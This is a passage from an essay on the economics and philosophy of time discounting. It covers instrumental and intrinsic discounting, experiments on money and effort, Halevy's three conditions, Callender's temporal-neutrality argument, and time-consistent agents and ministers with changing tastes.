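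Goetz refused to avoid his conclusion by choosing another discount function, because he held that only exponential discounting is consistent. But a rate of zero is also consistent, as are weights tied to calendar dates, so Strotz's theorem doesn't commit anyone to halving the future's weight every ten years. Goetz got that rate from the market. When a reader asked what the economy's doubling time had to do with utility, someone answered that to have money now, people will give up an amount of later money that grows exponentially with the delay. The same person said this amounts to discounting utility if utility is proportional to money, but called that a bad assumption.

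### Two explanations of the same investor

The most useful reply to Goetz came from a commenter who asked what we can learn about an agent's utility function by watching it invest. Suppose some investors always trade earlier money against later money at the market rate. Their utility functions might happen to give earlier assets more value, in exactly the ratio that the market will turn out to pay. Or they might want to buy something at a distant date, and value earlier money more because it will have grown more by then. The commenter found neither explanation quite realistic but thought the second was closer.

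Suppose an investor wants only a good that she will buy in year 50, and she can earn 7 per cent a year until then. A dollar received now will grow to $29.5 by year 50, and a dollar received in year 10 will grow to $15.0, so she values the dollar now at 1.97 times the later one. An investor who intrinsically discounts dollars at 7 per cent a year would value them in the same ratio, since 1.07 to the power 10 is 1.97. The two investors would make the same choice between any two payments before year 50, so we could not tell them apart by observing those choices, however many we saw.

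The investors' valuations differ when returns change. The table shows how much each investor values a dollar on various dates, compared with a dollar now. It assumes that investments earn 7 per cent for the first 20 years and nothing afterwards, as they might if growth ended.

| Year the dollar arrives | Wants a good in year 50 | Discounts dollars at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
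| 20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The first investor would choose $110 in year 30 over $100 in year 20, because she can keep either sum until year 50 and $110 buys more. The second would take the $100 unless waiting got her at least $197. If returns fell to 3 per cent instead of zero, the first investor would discount at 3 per cent. The second would borrow as much as anyone would lend her, since she would give up $1.07 next year for a dollar today and a bank would charge her only $1.03. They also differ after year 50, when the first investor has bought what she wanted and has no use for more money.

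So an agent who discounts for instrumental reasons does so only while the opportunities last. This undermines Goetz's use of the market rate, which he took from an economy that was doubling every ten years and applied to a world where, by his own assumptions, such doubling is impossible. In his galaxy, the number of stars within reach grows at a rate of 2/t, which is 20 per cent a year in year 10, 2 per cent in year 100 and 0.2 per cent in year 1,000. If returns on investment fell along with it, an agent with purely instrumental reasons would discount the year 1,001 very little compared with the year 1,000.

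When market returns fall, wealthy investors start using lower discount rates. This is some evidence for the instrumental explanation, which predicts the change, because explaining it by taste would require investors' tastes to change at the same time. But the evidence is only about money, which even a very impatient person discounts at the market rate in Fisher's model.

The commenter also described a case in which the first kind of investor builds agents to trade on her behalf. She programs them with a table of values in which each year's dollar counts for 7 per cent less than the last, and doesn't tell them about the purchase in year 50. If these agents examine their own choices, they will conclude that they simply like money sooner, though she gave them that preference for the sake of the later purchase. The commenter suspected that human learning does something similar, so that what began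 as a means comes to feel like an end. If so, a person who sincerely reports that she just prefers earlier rewards may have a preference that was only ever justified as a means to something else. Neither her behaviour nor her introspection would reveal this, and it isn't clear that there is any further fact about what she really values.

Competition between banks makes it even harder to learn about preferences from investors. In *The Arithmetic of Discounting*, the psychologist Peter Killeen points out that market forces would quickly push a bank with hyperbolic rates towards exponential ones. If such a bank paid simple interest of 10 per cent, a dollar would grow to $2.00 in ten years, but a customer who withdrew and redeposited her money every year would have $2.59. If the bank also lent on the same ten-year terms, she could borrow the dollar from it, repay $2.00 and keep 59 cents. Lenders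 would therefore have to compound their interest even if all their customers discounted hyperbolically.

### Money and effort

If people discounted only because earlier resources earn a return, they would discount money at the interest rate available to them and would hardly discount tedious work, which cannot be deposited to earn interest. Someone who postpones the work for a week might use the free hour to earn wages and invest them, but a week's interest at 5 per cent a year is only about 0.1 per cent.

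Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger compared choices about money and work in *Working over Time* (2015). For the work, students at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and played short games of Tetris on dates a week apart. They decided in advance how many tasks to do on each date, at various rates of exchange (for example, one task fewer on the first date might mean one and a half more on the second). When the first date arrived, they made the same decisions again, which directly tested whether their choices were consistent over time. The experimenters then carried out one of each student's choices, picked at random.

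When the work was about to begin, the students assigned about 9 per cent less of it to that day than they had a week earlier. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, their β for effort was about 0.9, so ten tasks next week felt about as bad as nine today. In a companion experiment with money, β was about 0.97, and there was little sign of inconsistency. When the students could make their earlier decision binding for free, 59 per cent did so, but very few would pay more than a trivial amount for the option.

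No market return can explain a discount of 10 per cent for a delay of one week, and students who want to bind themselves are not just responding to new information about how tired they are. The students were especially reluctant to start work immediately but discounted very little between one future week and another, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that people care steadily less about things the later they come.

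Cohen and colleagues, in the 2020 version of their review, also concluded that choices about money are a poor guide to how people discount what they experience. But the contrast with effort may be smaller than these studies suggest. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all using a method like the students' exchange rates. The type of reward explained more of the variation than anything else, but its effect weakened once they corrected for researchers' tendency to report the more striking results.

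People's discount rates for money are usually much higher than market rates, although the two should match if money is so easy to invest. Hypothetical questions and small stakes explain only part of the gap. In the early 1990s the American armed forces offered more than 65,000 people leaving the service a choice between a lump sum and a series of yearly payments. John Warner and Saul Pleeter (2001) found that the yearly payments were the better deal for anyone with a discount rate below about 17 per cent, at a time when government bonds paid about 7 per cent. More than half of the officers and over 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion.

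Someone who could borrow at 10 per cent should have taken the yearly payments and a loan. But many of these people were about to lose their wages, and a bank may not lend at 10 per cent to someone without a job. Others already had debts at more than 17 per cent, and for them the lump sum was a good investment. As with Fisher's saver who can't borrow, a person's very high rate for money may be weak evidence of how she weighs one year of her life against another.

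Some people don't think of the choice as a loan. Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams found in 1999 that participants demanded less for waiting if the experimenters told them the yearly interest rate each option implied and the rates they could get elsewhere. Doubts about payment also matter. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger took care in a 2012 experiment to make earlier and later payments equally reliable and equally convenient to collect, and found no extra preference for immediate money. Their participants still discounted at around 30 per cent a year, well above what a student could earn on savings.

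The claim that discount rates only reflect market returns is roughly right for decisions about money by investors who can borrow and lend freely. It is wrong for people who are short of cash, whose rates reflect how useful money would be to them today. It is also wrong for decisions about unpleasant work that is about to start, which don't involve money.

### Interest without impatience

Explaining discounting by interest also seems circular. Investors discount later money because they could earn interest on money they have now, but borrowers pay that interest, perhaps because they want things sooner. If that were their only reason, impatience would explain the interest that was supposed to explain why people look impatient.

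The Ramsey rule shows how to break the circle. In an economy where nobody has any pure time preference, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and η is 1.5, the interest rate is

0 + 1.5 × 2% = 3%

In an economy where people will be 2 per cent richer next year, an extra unit of consumption will do them about 3 per cent less good then, so they won't lend unless they get 3 per cent more back. Firms can pay this because machines produce more than they cost. They borrow to buy new machines that yield 5 per cent, then less productive ones, until the last yields only 3. Productivity and growth therefore keep the interest rate above zero, even though lenders and borrowers care equally about every year.

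Impatience can still raise the interest rate. If everyone in this economy had a pure time preference of 2 per cent and consumption grew as before, the rate would be 5 per cent. Market returns may therefore partly reflect impatience, and an investor who adopts the market rate for purely instrumental reasons also takes on a little of other people's time preference. Only the part of the rate that comes from growth changes when consumption falls. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, the rate would be −1.5 per cent without time preference, because people would accept a loss to move goods into the leaner years ahead. With a time preference of 2 per cent, it would be 0.5 per cent.

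Instrumental discounting doesn't explain why anyone ever spends her money. The investor who wants a good in year 50 knows when to stop investing. If she could buy it in any year and didn't mind when, then at 7 per cent she would always do better to wait, just as the go player always did better to take another lesson. Death or impatience would stop her from waiting forever. She would also stop postponing if extra goods mattered less to her the more she had. If she lives forever and has no time preference and an η of 1.5, her best plan at 7 per cent is to spend $2.33 of every $100 of her wealth in the first year and then increase her spending by about 4.7 per cent a year.

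## 2015 to 2026: which condition of rationality hyperbolic discounting breaks

Investment returns can explain why someone values later money less, but not why she would plan to wait for $110 and then take $100 when the day comes. Economists usually attribute such reversals to hyperbolic discounting, which they inferred from surveys that questioned people only once. That inference combines several assumptions, and in 2015 economists and philosophers began to test them separately and ask which of them rationality requires.

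### Three choices about two payments

Suppose someone makes three choices between $100 and $110 a week later:

- Choice A, in week 0: $100 that day or $110 in week 1
- Choice B, also in week 0: $100 in week 10 or $110 in week 11
- Choice C, in week 10: $100 that day or $110 in week 11

*Stationarity* requires A and B to match, since B only adds ten weeks to both delays. *Time consistency* requires B and C to match, since the payments and their dates are the same and only the moment of choice differs. *Time invariance* requires A and C to match, since both offer money today or more money in a week, and only the calendar date differs.

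In *Time Consistency* (2015), the economist Yoram Halevy pointed out that any two of these conditions imply the third. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, and the other two combinations work the same way. This holds for any pair of rewards and any dates, so nobody can break just one condition.

The table shows what someone who takes the $100 in choice A might do in the other two.

| A | B | C | Conditions broken | Who might choose this way |
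|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Take | Take | None | An exponential discounter |
| Take | Wait | Take | Stationarity, consistency | A hyperbolic discounter who counts from the present |
| Take | Wait | Wait | Stationarity, invariance | Someone short of cash now who expects to be paid by week 10 |
| Take | Take | Wait | Consistency, invariance | Someone who unexpectedly comes into money |

A survey conducted on a single day covers only A and B, so it can't distinguish the hyperbolic discounter from the person waiting for payday. Anyone who predicts a reversal from such a survey is assuming time invariance.

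### Asking the same people again

A few researchers have asked people to make the same choice twice. In *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012), Daniel Read, Shane Frederick and Mara Airoldi had participants choose several weeks ahead between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one, and then choose again just before the earlier sum was due. If people discount hyperbolically, most of those who change their minds should switch to the earlier sum. Instead, participants were equally likely to switch in either direction.

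Halevy designed his experiments to test all three conditions separately. At least half of his subjects were time consistent, and about three quarters of those were also stationary. Of the inconsistent subjects, about half were stationary. If exactly half were consistent, every 100 subjects would divide roughly like this:

| | Stationary | Not stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 38 | 12 |
| Inconsistent | 25 | 25 |

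Only the 25 people who were neither consistent nor stationary could be hyperbolic discounters of the usual kind. Some of them may also have violated invariance, since all three conditions can fail when someone makes many choices between different amounts. Another 37 people must have violated invariance, because they were either consistent or stationary but not both.

Wendy Janssens, Berber Kramer and Lisette Swart published results from a similar test in rural Nigeria in 2017. According to Callender, 43.4 per cent of their participants broke consistency, but only about half of those also broke stationarity. More people broke invariance than either other condition. Those who were inconsistent but stationary tended to be short of cash after losing income they had expected.

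A person in that position can reverse her choice without any time preference. Suppose she expects to have $200 to live on each week, and her utility is the logarithm of what she spends. She chooses $110 in week 11 over $100 in week 10. When week 10 comes, she has only $50. The $100 would triple her spending that week, while the $110 would raise the next week's spending by about half, so she takes the $100. Her discount function for utility has not changed; she reverses her choice because she has less money that week than she expected.

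These results show that a reversal over money is weak evidence of how someone discounts, but not that people discount utility exponentially. The students who transcribed Greek letters are better evidence of a special reluctance to start work today, because as a group they put work off. Unforeseen changes in individual lives would be less likely to shift a whole group in one direction.

### Neutral about now, neutral about dates

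If people often break invariance, the case for exponential discounting needs a reason why they shouldn't. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, looked for such a reason in the old idea that an event's position in time should not affect how much it matters.

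He observed that "position in time" has two meanings. It can mean whether an event is past, present or future, which changes as time passes. It can also mean the event's date, or whether it comes before or after another event, which never changes. Lincoln's assassination always comes before Kennedy's, but it was in the future only until 1865. Philosophers call descriptions of the first kind *tensed* and those of the second kind *tenseless*.

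A hyperbolic discounter cares about tense. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, gives the example of someone who hates cleaning his gutters and discounts at k = 1 per day. Cleaning them today seems twice as bad to him as cleaning them tomorrow, but cleaning them in 365 days seems only 0.3 per cent worse than cleaning them in 366. After 365 days, the earlier of those two days has become the present, and that change alone makes cleaning the gutters then seem twice as bad as cleaning them a day later.

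Callender's derivation has three steps:

1. If it doesn't matter which moment is the present, a person's preference between two dated rewards stays the same as the present moves. This is time consistency.
2. If calendar dates don't matter, her preference stays the same when we move the rewards and the moment of choice together. This is time invariance.
3. By Halevy's result, the two together imply stationarity. With Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms, stationarity implies exponential discounting.

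An exponential discounter gives distant rewards less weight, but she is neutral about the present in the sense that her preference between two payments doesn't depend on the present date. Any delay the payments share reduces their values in the same proportion, so the only part of their timing that affects her preference is the interval between them.

Callender concludes that economists who favour exponential discounting and philosophers who favour neutrality disagree less than they think. He cites David Brink, a defender of neutrality who allows someone to prefer a life that goes from rags to riches over the reverse. That person would endorse the preference at every age, so it doesn't favour whatever happens to be present. An exponential discounter can say the same about wanting good things early. Sidgwick would still have objected, because he thought that an experience coming earlier was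 no reason to care about it more.

Neutrality about the present is harder to accept when it covers the past. An exponential discounter who applies the same function to past events, like Bruno in Yudkowsky's example, gives older events more weight, whereas most of us care less about a pain once it is over. Weights that peak at the present and fall on both sides could model this, but the peak would move as time passed, so the weights would not be consistent. Callender suggests that neutralists could restrict their principle to the future, though they would then have to explain why tense matters in only one direction.

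### From a constant rate to zero

Like Strotz's theorem, the derivation fixes the shape of the discount function but not its steepness, because both kinds of neutrality allow the interval between two rewards to matter.

Callender considers *strict temporal neutrality* as a way to reach a discount rate of zero. A longer draft of his article, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, illustrates it with a person who prefers a red car to a blue one. Under this condition, she must prefer the red car no matter when each car arrives, even if she could have the blue one now and the red one only in a hundred years. She must also keep this preference all her life.

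Applied to money, this means that if she prefers $110 to $100 when both come today, she must also prefer $110 after any delay to $100 today. Any discount factor below 1 breaks this rule if the delay is long enough. A factor above 1 breaks it in the other direction, since she would prefer $100 in the distant future to $110 today, so only a factor of exactly 1 satisfies the rule.

Callender's formula for strict neutrality is weaker than this description. It requires only that an agent's preference between two outcomes that arrive together stay the same if both arrive on some other date. Every exponential discounter meets that requirement, because she discounts both outcomes by the same factor. To rule out a positive discount rate, the formula must cover outcomes that arrive on different dates, as the cars do.

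Even in its full form, strict neutrality will not persuade anyone who favours the present, because it comes close to stating the conclusion. Callender suspects that nobody can argue for a zero discount rate within the rules of economics. Economists follow David Hume in holding that we can criticise preferences only for being inconsistent with each other. A constant positive rate is consistent, so anyone who objects to it must hold that some consistent preferences are still unreasonable. Parfit held this about the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

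### When people change

Callender doubts both premises of his own argument. He calls it the best available argument for exponential discounting, but does not think it establishes a general standard.

Callender doubts consistency because people's tastes and values change, often without any irrationality. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, treats such change as a general problem for decision theory. Callender imagines someone who buys a bright orange car and explains that he preferred one ten years ago. We would think him strange rather than admirably consistent.

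One reply, which Brian Hedden discusses without endorsing, is that only a person's *ultimate* preferences have to stay fixed. Someone who used to love coffee ice cream and now loves chocolate may always have wanted whichever flavour she would most enjoy. Callender objects that this makes the standard impossible to test, because we could redescribe any change of mind as the effect of a deeper preference that never changed. Another reply lets a person's preferences about her own preferences settle the conflict. She might choose coffee because she wants to be the sort of person who likes it. But it isn't clear why such aspirations should always win, since people also learn from what they enjoy that they aspired to the wrong thing. Pettigrew's own solution, which pools the preferences of a person's different selves, doesn't guarantee consistency either.

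I don't think these cases do much to excuse the hyperbolic discounter. The man's taste in cars changed over ten years, but the hyperbolic discounter still values $100 on the day she gets it as much as she always did, and her discount function hasn't changed either. Strotz excluded new information and unforeseen changes of taste when he asked whether people would keep to their plans, so his theorem doesn't imply that the man should buy the orange car.

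Callender accepts this for short periods. Someone who sets an alarm at night can expect to be much the same person in the morning and still to need her job. He thinks exponential discounting is the right policy in such cases but suspects they are rare. Yet they include many of the best-known failures of self-control, such as staying in bed or putting off a day's work, where the person has had little time to change.

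### Ageing, death and the calendar

Time invariance is even less plausible as a general rule. Someone who expects to be dead by 2080 has a good reason to discount what she would receive that year, and that reason depends on the date.

Some economists have therefore kept consistency and given up invariance. H. S. Burness in 1976 and Nicolas Drouhin in 2009 both described hyperbolic discounting that causes no preference reversals. Callender explains that in their models, as with the calendar-date weights in Strotz's theory, the date of choice does not affect how the agent compares two rewards. Mortality is a reason to use such weights.

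Suppose a patient who has just had a dangerous operation has a 1/(1 + 0.02t) chance of surviving to week t, so her weekly risk of death starts at 2 per cent and falls to 1 per cent by week 50. If she discounts only for that risk, her weights are hyperbolic. In week 50 she discounts the next week at 1 per cent, not 2 per cent, because she has largely recovered by then. She breaks stationarity and invariance, but she never reverses a preference merely because time has passed.

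For most adults, the risk of dying rises with age. In rich countries it is roughly 0.2 per cent a year at forty and 5 per cent at eighty. A person who discounts for mortality should therefore expect her discount rate to rise as she ages, while a hyperbolic discounter's rate falls with delay. So mortality can justify a changing discount rate, but rarely the declining one found in experiments.

In 2014, Simone Galperti and Bruno Strulovici raised a different objection, based on anticipation. They argued that stationarity compares real consumption now with consumption that a person only imagines, and that the two differ radically because real consumption involves the body and the senses. Callender thinks this difference makes it very demanding to insist that the person's later preferences match her earlier ones. But next week's dinner will involve the body and the senses too. She only imagines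 it today because of her position in time, and a temporal neutralist will reply that this position shouldn't matter. Böhm-Bawerk made a similar point against Jevons when he distinguished estimating a future pleasure from enjoying the thought of it.

Groups must also choose between invariance and consistency. In 2015 the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed that if people discount exponentially at different rates, any efficient way of combining their preferences is time inconsistent unless it follows one person's preferences alone. Their argument assumes that the group discounts in the same way whenever it chooses.

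Suppose a couple shares everything. His yearly discount factor is 0.5 and hers is 0.9, and they average their weights. Their joint weights for this year and the next two are 1, 0.7 and 0.53, so they plan to give year 2 about 76 per cent of the weight of year 1. If they take a fresh average in year 1, they give year 2 only 70 per cent, so they may abandon the plan. They can avoid this by keeping their original weights, but that breaks invariance. It also means that after ten years his discount weight has fallen to 0.001 and hers to 0.35, so her preferences determine nearly all their decisions. He might reasonably prefer to take fresh averages, even if they sometimes reverse their plans.

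### Agents whose discounting changes with age

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, who work on the theory of artificial intelligence, gave the general condition for consistency in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2014). Their agents try to collect as much discounted reward as they can, and may use a different discount function at every age. Write w(s, t) for the weight that an agent gives at time s to a reward at a later time t. The agent is time consistent if and only if, for each s, there is a positive number c(s) such that

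w(s, t) = c(s) × w(0, t) for every t from s onwards

As the agent gets older, it may scale all its remaining weights up or down, but it must keep their proportions the same. Scaling doesn't change which plan is best, whereas changing the proportions reverses the agent's preference in some choice. For example, suppose an agent at time 0 gives dates 5 and 6 the weights 0.6 and 0.4, and at time 5 gives them 1 and 0.8. It can have 10 units on date 5 or 14 on date 6. At time 0 it prefers the 10 units, which are worth 6 against 5.6. At time 5 it prefers to wait for the 14 units, which are now worth 11.2 against 10.

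The condition also applies to agents that look only a limited distance ahead. Suppose a prize is worth 1 unit on day 1 and grows by 1 unit a day until the agent claims it. An agent that counts every reward up to day 1,000 equally, and nothing afterwards, will claim the prize on day 1,000. The weight it gives each day never changes, so it is consistent. An agent that counts only today and the next nine days will plan on day 1 to claim the prize on day 10, then plan on day 2 to claim it on day 11, and so on, so it will never claim the prize. The machine that Yudkowsky worried about, which plans a thousand years ahead, could be of either kind, depending on whether its horizon is a fixed date or moves forward with the present.

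Lattimore and Hutter proved that an inconsistent agent can always find a policy that is best at each age, given what it will do at later ages. Strotz called this consistent planning. In the example, the agent might expect to claim the prize only on days that are multiples of ten. On day 10 it will claim the prize, because the next opportunity is day 20, just outside its horizon. On the nine days before, it will wait, because day 10 is within its horizon and the prize is still growing. So the agent gets 10 units instead of nothing, with the same short horizon.

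They also proved that agents whose discounting is nearly consistent behave nearly consistently. This supports Callender's point that someone whose discount function is almost exponential may never meet a choice that reveals the difference. She fails Strotz's test, but calling her irrational for that would be excessive.

### Time and what happens in it

A defender of invariance can agree that death, birthdays and income matter, and say that the condition covers only pure time preference. Callender's most ambitious objection is that this leaves almost nothing for the condition to cover. To test whether dates matter in themselves, we would have to move everything else along with them. If we moved a woman's birthday by a year, we would also have to move her birth, her friends and the party. Moving the whole history of the world would only give the same moments new names. Nobody has reason to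 care about the new names, but that doesn't tell anyone how to discount in a world where people age.

He compares time with distance. People pay to live close to a park and far from a rubbish dump, and they explain this by noise, smells, roads and bridges, not by a general rate at which value falls per mile. He suspects that people likewise care about delay for many different reasons, and that this is why researchers find so many patterns in choices over time.

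Three philosophers published replies in 2021. Preston Greene, who thinks that the right rate is zero, argued that a preference is irrational if it rests even partly on pure time preference, so we needn't completely separate pure time preference from other motives. Callender answers with the example of a baseball game across town. The stadium is too far away for him to want to go, but he minds the distance only because of the traffic. He would go if he could be transported there instantly, and he would enjoy the walk if the stadium were next door. He sees no separate dislike of distance in this preference, and doubts that we can find a pure time preference in our choices about time either.

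His example shows only that a pure component need not exist. If someone would accept a slightly worse headache to have it next year instead of next month, and gives no reason except the delay, that is evidence of a pure time preference, though she may have overlooked another motive. Till Grüne-Yanoff suggested that a good theory might attribute part of a person's behaviour to such a preference even if nobody can isolate it in practice.

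Katie Steele avoided the problem in her reply by putting everything that depends on the calendar into the utility of the outcome, leaving only the effect of nearness in the discount function. Strotz had treated his birthday champagne this way, as a different and better good than champagne the day after. The discount function then satisfies invariance by construction, so it must be exponential if it is also to be consistent.

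Callender likes this reply because it focuses on preferences that change only because the present has moved. It makes the conclusion easier to defend but much narrower. The patient recovering from her operation no longer counts against exponential discounting, since her falling risk of death is now part of what each future week is worth to her. For the same reason, we can infer little about her discount function from her choices between sums of money until someone has measured that risk and everything else that makes particular dates important to her.

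### Ministers with different tastes

Governments apply the same discount schedule for decades while the people who use it change. The economist Craig Webb asked what principle could justify this in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (April 2026). In his model, the decision maker at each date may have a completely different utility function, but the weight on a future period depends only on how far away it is. The decision maker does not anticipate later changes of taste, and Webb compares them to a politician who enjoys power as if it would last for ever.

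His method compares the weights of periods without relying on anyone's tastes. Suppose a minister considers two plans equally good. The first gives an ordinary outcome in period P, and the second gives the same outcome in period Q. The plans may differ in any way at other times. If a better outcome replaces the ordinary one in both plans, each plan gains the improvement in utility multiplied by the weight of its period. If the minister now prefers the first plan, P must have more weight. The size of the improvement doesn't matter, so the test works for both a minister who loves parks and one who loves roads.

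Webb's main theorem concerns a condition he calls *time tradeoff invariance*. If today's minister gives two periods equal weight, then a later minister must give equal weight to the two periods at the same distances from her. This condition and some basic axioms about ordering and continuity all hold if and only if the ministers all use the same fixed schedule of weights, whatever their tastes.

A fixed schedule may have a falling rate. To get a constant rate, Webb adds *time tradeoff consistency*, which requires that if two periods with fixed dates have equal weights, they still have equal weights as the moment of choice moves forward. The table shows the shares of total weight that two schedules give to two periods. In the first schedule, the share of total weight more than t years ahead is 1/(1 + 0.1t). The second has a constant rate of about 12 per cent a year.

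| Schedule | Year of decision | 2036 to 2041 | 2041 to 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rate | 2026 | 10% | 15% |
| Falling rate | 2036 | 33% | 33% |
| Constant rate | 2026 | 13% | 13% |
| Constant rate | 2036 | 46% | 46% |

Under the falling schedule, a minister in 2026 would rather provide her favourite public good for the later fifteen years than for the earlier five. Her successor in 2036 is indifferent between the two periods, whatever good he favours. Since the test doesn't depend on taste, their disagreement must come from the schedule. Webb concludes that Britain's falling schedule breaks time tradeoff consistency and that a constant American rate respects it. (He cites the 2 per cent rate of 2023, which the United States has since withdrawn.)

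Webb also proposes detecting a falling rate by finding the date that divides a period into two parts of equal weight and checking whether it comes before the middle. This test does not work as he states it, because the next twenty years divide at year five under both the constant and the falling schedule in the table. An early dividing point shows only that sooner years get more weight. To detect a falling rate, we have to check whether the dividing point moves when the whole period is further away. For a twenty-year period that starts in ten years, the dividing point is 6.7 years in under the falling schedule and still five years in under the constant one.

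Webb's second theorem partly answers Callender's worry about changing selves. Someone can discount at a constant rate even if her tastes change, as long as she keeps weighing periods of time in the same proportions. But constant discounting doesn't guarantee that she will carry out her plans. If one minister begins a park and the next prefers a road, the second may cancel the park even though both discount at the same constant rate.
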